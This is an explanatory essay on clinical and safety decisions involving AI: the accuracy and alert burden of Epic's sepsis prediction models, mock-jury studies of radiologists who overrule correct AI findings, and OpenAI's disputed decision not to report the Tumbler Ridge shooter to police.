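Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model trained on past records to predict which patients would develop sepsis. The model gives each patient a score, and an alert goes off when the score rises above a threshold the hospital chooses.

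Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published much about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It flagged only 33% of the stays with sepsis.

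A positive predictive value of 12% isn't damning by itself for a condition this uncommon. The trouble was how little the alert told anyone. A flag raised the chance of sepsis from 7% to 12%, and the absence of a flag lowered it only to about 5%. The model's AUC was 0.63. This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. (MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different thing.)

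According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold with fewer false alerts would suit attending physicians and nurses. A larger share of the alerts would then have been correct, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's press release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise. Later tests elsewhere gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large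 differences between sites.

Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases, the results were as follows:

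| Health system | Sepsis among all patients tested | Sepsis among flagged patients | Alerts for each case that begins within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

A flag raised the probability that a patient had sepsis about elevenfold at MetroHealth and threefold at Michigan. The new model caught nearly twice the share of sepsis cases at Michigan as the old one did in 2021, while the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was similar, at 13% compared with 12%. The newer result came from a group with less sepsis and used a different definition of it.

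The last column looks much worse than the one before it because it counts alerts rather than patients. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, most of them long before sepsis begins or when it never does. The per-patient figure is useful to a hospital manager deciding how many patients to put on a watch list, while the per-alert figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts keep appearing on the screen.

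In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the new model's accuracy per patient and per prediction. They ran it silently on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston, without retraining it. Per patient, 14.5% of warnings were correct, or about six false warnings for each true one. Per prediction, 4% were correct, or 24 false warnings for each true one. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Prediction may be easier in emergency departments. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test on 35,076 emergency visits, published by Currey and Tarabichi in 2025, in which the AUC was 0.90 per patient.

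Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend some form of silencing for repeat alerts. In their simulation, silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though the remaining ones were still mostly false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same thing, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and silencing then blocks the true alert that would have followed. They tested a version that the hospitals had not adapted, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. A hospital can check this on its own records before it turns silencing on.

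The share of false alerts also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing its alerts to clinicians. The records contained 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of cases under the broader definition, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis. Some dismissals that appear wrong under one definition are therefore correct under another.

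### What to do with a sepsis alert

Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would be poor medicine. Even at the best of the four health systems, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis, and unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects, encourage resistant bacteria and can distract doctors from the real illness. Ignoring every alert from the newer model isn't defensible either. Flagged patients had a 13% to 26% chance of having sepsis, which killed about one in ten of those who had it in these hospitals, and that risk is high enough to justify checking them.

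Checking the patient after every alert takes little enough time to be justified, if the hospital organises the checks. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to check a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and recent tests. At 21 to 35 alerts for each case in the next 12 hours, the checks take about 1.75 to 3 hours of nursing time per case. That is reasonable if early warning changes the treatment, which Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure. They suggest bedside checks by nurses and short team meetings to sort the true alerts from the false. If every alert went to a doctor responsible for thirty patients, the doctor would be tempted to close them unread.

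A clinician can reasonably respond to the first alert on a patient by checking whether infection is plausible and whether a colleague is already treating it. Often a colleague already is. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. Part of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from scores produced after doctors had begun to worry. If the tests are under way, closing the alert is a deliberate decision not to act, and nothing is lost. On a second or third alert, it is sensible to ask what has changed since the last check.

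Closing the first alert on a patient nobody has assessed, without opening the chart, is much harder to defend. Deciding to "monitor" a patient is also much harder to defend if nobody follows up, which was the most common failure in the Boston practices. A clinician who checks for infection, finds no sign of it and turns out to be wrong is far easier to defend, provided a competent colleague would have made the same check.

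Clinicians should also be careful about what they infer when no alert comes. Relaxing because there is no alert is automation bias, just as much as treating every flagged patient is. At the setting in the table, the new model missed 40% of cases. It gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before then.

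Whoever chose the model and its threshold bears much of the responsibility. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version of its sepsis model. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients that version flagged in the four health systems had sepsis. The new version did better at every site. A hospital that keeps the original without testing it on its own patients, and then blames its nurses for ignoring the alerts, is at fault in the same way as the barge owner who left nobody aboard.

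## Radiologists who reject an AI finding, and how mock jurors judge them

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, can reject an AI warning as easily as a prescriber can close a drug alert, but if the rejection was a mistake, it is much easier to prove afterwards. The scan stays on file, and anyone who knows where the bleed or tumour was can look for it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 paper, some institutions also keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. A patient's lawyer can then show a jury the AI's warning next to the signed report in which the radiologist found nothing wrong.

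In the cases below, an AI correctly marks a scan as abnormal, the radiologist looks at the scan and disagrees, and the patient is harmed as a result. Everyone agrees that the radiologist made an error, but they dispute whether a careful radiologist could have made it.

### The standard of care

The element of negligence at issue here is breach, which courts judge by the medical standard of care. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), an article in a managed-care journal, gives the version of this standard that participants in one experiment read. It says radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances of the case. They don't have to be right every time, so missing a bleed is not a breach if it is so faint that most competent radiologists would miss it.

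Jurors can't judge how hard a bleed was for a radiologist to see, so they depend on expert witnesses. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compare the use of experts in the United States and Germany. In the United States, each side hires its own experts, and a lay jury decides whose account of reasonable practice is more convincing. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. In both countries, the patient generally has to prove the breach.

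Courts in both legal systems once relied heavily on customary practice, but they now ask what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances, given the knowledge and resources available. An AI warning is one of those circumstances, so an expert can testify about what a competent radiologist would have done after seeing it. If custom were the only test, the warning might count for little until most radiologists used such software.

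### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 paper in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's opinion changes the verdict. They asked members of the public to decide whether a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis was liable. In one case, read by 652 people, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Another 682 people read about a missed lung cancer that ended in the patient's death.

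Each participant read one of five versions of the case:

- The case did not mention AI.
- The AI had also found nothing.
- The AI had also found nothing, and participants learned that 1% of its "nothing found" results were wrong (its false omission rate).
- The AI had found the abnormality.
- The AI had found the abnormality, and participants learned that 50% of its warnings were wrong (its false discovery rate).

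In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, and half did when the AI also missed the bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). The share rose to 72.9% when the AI found the bleed, and it was 78.7% when the AI found the cancer in the cancer case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Mock jurors in the cancer case also sided with the patient more often when the AI disagreed with the radiologist than when it agreed.

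If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people in the brain-bleed case. The gap of 17 percentage points between "no AI" and "the AI found it" would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 28 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Chance could easily explain the six-point gap between "no AI" and "the AI missed it too". The radiologist's defence was therefore clearly weaker when the AI had found the bleed, but got little or no help when the AI had missed it too.

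Bernstein calls the first effect an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That may be part of the reason, but some of the penalty is reasonable. A correct warning is evidence that the bleed was detectable, and it gave the radiologist a specific reason to look harder. A doctor who reports a clear scan after a warning therefore has more to explain than one who received none.

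### Error rates as evidence in court

Participants who learned the AI's error rate judged the radiologist less harshly. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they knew the AI's 1% false omission rate. Knowing its 50% false discovery rate made participants less inclined to blame a radiologist who had rejected a correct warning.

A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear both figures, but jurors could easily misread them. A warning with a false discovery rate of 50% can be informative, even though the rate sounds like a coin toss. If 5% of scans of this kind show a bleed, the warning raises the chance of one from 5% to 50%. When the patient is about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse, that chance easily justifies a few more minutes with the scan. The figure therefore helps a radiologist who looked again carefully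 and still saw nothing, but it does very little for one who dismissed the warning without looking.

The 1% figure can also be misleading. If only 1% of scans contain a bleed, a program that never flags anything will be wrong in 1% of its "nothing found" results. A low false omission rate may therefore show only that bleeds are rare. To judge how much weight the AI's result deserved, a court would also need to know what share of bleeds the program detects, what share of scans without a bleed it flags, and how common bleeds are among similar patients. Ideally, these figures should come from the hospital where the scan took place.

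The radiologist's own record would be even better evidence, because without it the jury knows only about the one rejection that went wrong. A department could log every disagreement with the AI and later check who was right. A radiologist who had rejected 200 warnings and been right about 195 of them could then show a jury that those rejections rested on skill.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

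The same team's second experiment varied the radiologist's workflow but kept the error the same. It appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026 as *The Radiologist-AI Workflow and the Risk of Medical Malpractice Claims*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed, the treating doctor ordered a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no evidence of a bleed. The patient received the drug, and the bleed worsened and caused irreversible brain damage.

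In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist first read it without the AI and found no bleed, then read it again after the warning and reached the same conclusion.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who found a breach of duty | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the AI's warning | 106 of 142 | 74.7% |
| Before the warning and again after it | 74 of 140 | 52.9% |

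The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The first row is close to the 72.9% from the earlier experiment, which used the same case, so the penalty for rejecting a correct warning doesn't look like a fluke of one sample. The second row is near the 56% from the earlier "no AI" version. As AJMC points out, jurors judged a radiologist who did a double reading about as harshly as one who had no AI.

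The error, the warning and the injury were identical in both versions. If anything, the radiologist who read the scan twice did worse, missing the same bleed both times. But the two readings gave participants evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion and then gone back to the scan when the AI disagreed. In the single-read version, participants could not tell whether the radiologist had searched the scan carefully or glanced at it and dismissed the warning, and many seem to have assumed the radiologist only glanced.

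AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on a radiology news site, suggests instead that the single reading may come across as passive deference to the AI. That fits the facts poorly, since the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions. Participants may have been rewarding effort. In the double reading, the radiologist looked twice, and looked the first time without knowing the AI's answer. A third version, with two readings both after the warning, would separate the effect of effort from the effect of independence. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not explore the reasons behind the verdicts.

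The study also didn't test whether reading twice catches more bleeds. AuntMinnie reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect it to, because a radiologist who looks first without the AI can't anchor on its answer. That is plausible, but the radiologist may instead anchor on their own first opinion and use the second reading to confirm it. If the second reading becomes a formality, it protects the hospital legally without helping the patient.

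Reading scans twice also takes time, and Bettelheim notes that it isn't clear whether doctors can find that time. A department could save some of it by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, then requiring a second look only at scans that the radiologist cleared but the AI flagged. If the AI flags one scan in ten, this adds at most one extra reading for every ten scans. It also produces a dated record of the first opinion, which a radiologist would want in court.

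### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. It is especially strong with images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once somebody points out an abnormality to a jury, it becomes so obvious that lay people can see it. He says they then find it hard to excuse a specialist who was paid to see it, above all when the delay deprived a patient of the chance of a cure.

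Every participant in both experiments knew from the start that the patient had a bleed or a cancer. This may help explain why more than half blamed the radiologist even when there was no AI in the story. Hindsight can't by itself explain the differences between versions, because participants in all of them had it. But a correct AI warning may strengthen hindsight bias by making the bleed seem obvious. Researchers could test this by asking some participants to judge the radiologist's decision before they learn the outcome.

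Lawsuits add another bias, because patients sue only over the rejections that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, and half of the warnings are false. A good radiologist rejects 480 of the 500 false warnings and, by mistake, 10 of the 500 true ones, so about 98% of the rejections are right. Ten patients may have grounds to sue, and the jury in each case will hear that the AI correctly flagged a finding that the radiologist rejected. The 480 correct rejections, which spared patients a false diagnosis, will never reach court. By contrast, experts who reviewed dismissed drug alerts saw both sound and bad dismissals.

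### How far a mock jury is from a real one

The participants read a short description online and answered questions about it. They heard no experts, saw no scan and did not deliberate. Real trials over missed findings are very different. Berman & Simmons (2026), a Maine law firm, describes a trial it won in June 2026 for a man left paralysed after a radiologist missed a bony growth in his spinal canal. The jury heard thirteen expert witnesses over nearly two weeks, deliberated for about three hours and awarded $23.1 million. The case also involved doctors who later dismissed the man's symptoms, and the firm's account does not mention AI.

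In a real trial, the radiologist's expert might persuade jurors that the bleed was very hard to see or that the AI often raises false alarms. The patient's expert would argue the opposite, so testimony could narrow or widen the AI penalty. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor predictions of real verdicts. The differences between versions of the case are more informative because the researchers assigned people to versions at random.

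Medical training does not seem to remove the penalty. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German hospital doctors to judge a physician whose patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. The lay participants imagined they were jurors, and the doctors imagined they were medical experts. Both groups rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings when the AI had recommended the standard dose.

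| Group | Physician accepted the AI's advice | Physician rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |

A physician who rejects standard advice departs from both ordinary practice and the AI's recommendation, so the table mixes two faults. The American results allow a cleaner comparison. When the physician gave the non-standard dose, the average rating was 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. The same treatment with the same bad result was therefore rated about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported the same overall pattern in an earlier experiment that used the same story with 2,000 Americans, so the pattern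 has lasted through several years of rapid change in AI.

The effect is modest, and every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale. Choosing a dose also differs from missing a bleed on a scan, because a reasonable doctor can defend either dose, whereas the bleed was either there or not. The German doctors all worked at academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts. Even so, they penalised rejecting the AI's standard advice about as heavily as the American public did, which suggests that naive jurors are not the only people who hold disagreement with an AI against a doctor.

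### Agreeing with the AI to avoid blame

If rejecting a warning is legally dangerous, some radiologists may start accepting warnings that they believe to be false. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury experiments, says in Penn State's account that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because the disagreement will be used against them if they turn out to be wrong. When radiologists accept these warnings, patients go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for the tests. Fear of lawsuits is already common in the profession. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named it as a source of stress.

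Radiologists who accept every AI warning to protect themselves would be showing a form of automation bias, and this could do more harm than a few unnecessary scans. If half of the warnings are false, they will report a bleed that isn't there in half of the flagged patients. A false report of bleeding can lead a stroke patient's doctor to withhold t-PA, which lets a clot go on damaging the brain. These radiologists would also have stopped telling true warnings from false ones, which is the reason for having a doctor check them.

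Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that jurors blame a radiologist less once they know how often the AI is wrong. Radiologists who expect a court to hear those error rates therefore have less reason to defer to the AI. This protection works only if someone has the figures, the judge admits them and the jury understands them. The radiologist also has to trust, while reading the scan and perhaps years before any trial, that all this will happen. A recorded first opinion is more dependable because it exists from the day of the reading, though even with a double reading 53% of participants found a breach.

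No experiment has yet shown that radiologists in practice change their reports for fear of juries. The mock-jury studies measured how the public assigns blame, not how doctors respond to it. Many radiologists worry about being sued, so it is reasonable to infer that the prospect of blame affects their reports, but the size of any effect is unknown.

### Courts and legislators by late 2026

Press coverage up to late November 2026 does not appear to include a malpractice ruling about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning. Bettelheim reports that experts see few established precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology. Such a case may have gone unreported, because most malpractice claims settle privately. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, for example, reports that a patient's husband turned down several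 settlement offers that would have required him to stay silent about the case. An Oregon jury later found a radiologist negligent.

The gap may also exist because lawsuits take years to follow a new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's finding that the first lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

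The closest real cases involve the companies that make the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability in 2023 because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In Texas, patients have sued over injuries during sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features. An Arabic newspaper article on medical AI in court, Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*, reports that a Texas appeals court refused the manufacturer's request over redacted documents in September 2026. The court did not rule on whether the system had injured anyone.

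On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants developers to disclose performance data, which would give radiologists the error rates that helped them with mock jurors. Legal protection would give radiologists less reason to agree with the AI out of fear of liability. But if it covered every rejection, it would also protect a radiologist who dismissed a warning without reading it.

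A California law described in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* instead requires health facilities, as employers, to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI. The hospital, not the radiologist, usually decides whether the AI's answer appears before or after the radiologist's own reading.

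## OpenAI's decision not to report a flagged user before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who had been describing gun violence. Staff read the conversations and considered telling the police, but OpenAI closed the account and did not report the user. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old called Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself.

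Like the radiologists in the mock trials, OpenAI's staff reviewed what the machine had flagged before the company deliberately chose not to report the user. The people suing OpenAI accuse it of misjudging the danger, not of inattention. That is harder to judge than a missed bleed, because the bleed was already on the scan, whereas OpenAI had to predict what a stranger would do.

### What OpenAI admits

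O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canadian ministers sixteen days after the shooting. After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but made no referral because, in O'Leary's words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The company had already confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

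Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it didn't detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Both sides agree that the account existed, but the claim that nobody at OpenAI knew about it earlier comes from the company itself.

O'Leary did not describe the banned conversations. The most detailed public report is an investigation by the American magazine Mother Jones, *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which says that Van Rootselaar had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. She later told ChatGPT, from her second account, that she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario hadn't been real. OpenAI has not admitted these details, and some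 of them rest on her own later description of the conversations.

On 10 February, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* puts the number of injured at 27. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a public letter for not alerting the police. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent, since a company can regret a decision that was reasonable at the time.

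### Who wanted to call the police

OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about what happened between the review and the ban. The table compares OpenAI's position with the allegations in two sets of lawsuits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the allegations by students and school staff, and *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the province's.

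| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff recommend a report? | Yes. The investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). | Staff considered a report. |
| Who decided against it? | Students and school staff blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, with Altman's approval. The province blames Altman and other senior executives. | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him. |
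| Why? | Students and school staff say it was to protect the company's image. | The case did not meet the threshold, and public relations played no part. |
| Would a report have prevented the shooting? | The province says yes. | OpenAI denies responsibility and says much of the evidence on causation is in Canada. |

Some staff probably wanted to call the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April, following the *Wall Street Journal*, that a group of employees debated the question and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold. It is less clear how many employees favoured a report. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites the *Journal* as saying about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to contact the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler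 Ridge shooting lawsuits*, gives the plaintiffs' figure as two reviewers.

It matters a good deal how many people wanted to report the user. If only two out of twelve did, the leaders may have sided with most of those who had read the conversations. The decision looks much worse if the whole investigations team recommended a report and executives who hadn't read the conversations refused.

The allegation about Lehane is weaker than the allegation that staff urged a report. The complaint that Bond quotes makes it "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs think it is true but don't yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the Lehane allegation absolutely false and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. But in the statements that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or deny that staff urged a report.

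### What "credible and imminent" leaves out

OpenAI's rule, as Edelson quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A risk is credible if the person may well intend the harm and be able to cause it, and imminent if the harm is about to happen. The rule required both, so someone seriously planning an attack for next spring would not meet it, and neither would someone obviously joking about an attack tonight.

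O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Reviewers in June 2025 were presumably looking for most or all of these. The conversations that led to the ban concerned guns and, if Mother Jones is right, included a target, but no published account mentions a date.

OpenAI seems to have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. There is no public evidence that Van Rootselaar was about to attack anyone then, and the attack came nearly eight months later in a different place. But this also exposes a fault in OpenAI's rule, which required a threat to be imminent. The cost rule has no separate test of imminence, because a killing eight months away is as bad as one tomorrow, and the police have more time to prevent it.

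The best reason to wait when a danger isn't imminent is that better evidence may turn up. A therapist who is unsure about a patient can see the patient again next week. OpenAI gave up that chance when it banned the account because, as far as it knew, it could no longer see what Van Rootselaar was writing and wouldn't find out if her plans became more definite. That made the June decision not to report her close to final, and a test of imminence is a poor basis for a final decision. Anyone could have made this criticism on the day of the ban, without hindsight.

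OpenAI may have had a legal reason for insisting on imminence. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what some companies may disclose about their users' messages, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company that thought the Act covered its chatbot would hesitate to report anything less urgent. In December 2026, however, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding only whether to keep documents secret, so the question may come up again.

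OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its reporting rule before the shooting. On 26 February 2026 O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. She added that OpenAI would report the account under the new protocol if it were discovered today, but she didn't mention anyone going back over accounts that the company had closed under the old one. Rereading the recent cases on which staff had disagreed would have taken little work, and it would probably have led staff to review this account again.

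The date could also matter in court. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence using safety improvements the defendant made after an injury, partly because allowing it would discourage improvements. That protection doesn't cover changes made before the injury.

### Was the rule wrong, or its application?

The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI's threshold was unreasonable or that the company applied a reasonable threshold badly. They concentrate on the second argument, alleging that trained investigators judged the threat credible and that executives overruled them to protect the company's reputation. The risk of deaths either "never factored into the calculation" or was one the company considered acceptable to protect its brand, according to complaints quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

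If the plaintiffs can prove this, the decision would be deliberate but still hard to defend, because the company would have weighed the wrong things. Bad publicity is a kind of burden, but a jury is unlikely to give it much weight against people's lives.

OpenAI responds that its staff set standards for difficult cases and try to apply them while protecting users' privacy. O'Leary stressed that the company judged the account on what it could see at the time. This is a fair point, because anyone reading the conversations now is susceptible to hindsight bias.

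But if staff did recommend a report, OpenAI's leaders had received both an automated flag, which probably picks up a great many harmless people, and advice from employees who had read the conversations. The advice deserved far more weight, though how much more depends on how often employees gave such advice. Leaders needed a very good reason to refuse if investigators urged a police report only five times a year, but if investigators did so a thousand times a year, leaders had to expect that most of the people concerned would never hurt anyone.

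OpenAI must know roughly which of these is closer to the truth, but no figure appears to be public. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people examining such safety systems are those who make money from them. In the letter, O'Leary promises work on transparency about reports to the police. To be useful, the figures would have to include cases where staff recommended a report but the company did not make one.

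### How many harmless users a lower threshold would expose

O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users", but OpenAI does not seem to have published how many accounts it flags for violence or how many it reports. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the problem works.

Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, 20 of which belong to people who will later attack somebody. Suppose too that the reviewers are fairly good at telling these people from the other users, with a d′ of about 2.6. The table shows what happens when the company requires less evidence before reporting a user.

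| Threshold | Future attackers reported, out of 20 | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | about 100 | 5.7% |
| Medium | 12 | about 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Loose | 18 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in all three rows. Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one catches six more attackers and sends the police after 900 more harmless people, or 150 for each extra attacker. Moving from medium to loose also catches six more attackers, but sends the police after 1,500 more harmless people for each one.

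A report helps only if the police can do something with it. If they prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about, the medium threshold means about 600 extra inquiries into harmless people for each extra attack prevented, and the loose one means about 6,000. Many people would probably accept 600 short police visits to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 6,000. Whether people would accept the inquiries also depends heavily on what the police do. A polite conversation at the door takes an hour and causes some embarrassment. An armed raid, or a police file kept on a teenager into adulthood, is much worse. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police are dangerous to the people they investigate, so a threshold that makes sense in Canada could be reckless elsewhere.

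These numbers are a good reason not to report every flagged account, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision, because the reviewers were not looking at an average flagged account. In the illustration, a flagged user starts with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a future attacker. Suppose the reviewers then find evidence that is 100 times as common among future attackers as among harmless users, perhaps a real target with the user named as the killer. The chance rises to about 2%. If the police would prevent one such attack in four, and an attack would kill two people, about a hundred such reports would save one life.

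A hundred police inquiries to save one life seems well worth it, at least where the police are competent and restrained. But that estimate depends on the invented factor of 100. If the same evidence were only five times as common among future attackers, the chance would be 0.1%, and it would take about 2,000 reports to save a life. People who write violent fiction also use real places and put themselves in the story. So the dispute over whether the threat was credible is largely about how unusual these conversations were among all the violent ones OpenAI's reviewers read, which the company is in the best position to answer.

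### Privacy, and steps short of calling the police

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) favours a limited duty to report dangerous users but also sets out the privacy objection. People discuss their relationships, health and legal troubles with chatbots. A company that could be liable for missing a dangerous user has a reason to search everyone's conversations more thoroughly, and governments could misuse what it finds. The duty would also affect many more people than a therapist's does, because an AI company has millions of users.

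False reports could also harm people who are not reported. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop talking about them if a conversation can lead to a police visit. Some of them, and the people around them, would have been safer if they had kept talking.

Lior replies that confidentiality is weaker for software than for therapy, which makes disclosure easier to justify. This is doubtful because, although the law may protect a chatbot conversation less than a therapy session, a user who thought it was private suffers just as much when it reaches the police. A better reply is that the user had already lost much of their privacy, since OpenAI's software had scanned the conversations and its employees had read them. Reporting the user would also have disclosed one person's messages to the police, which is serious for that person but isn't mass surveillance.

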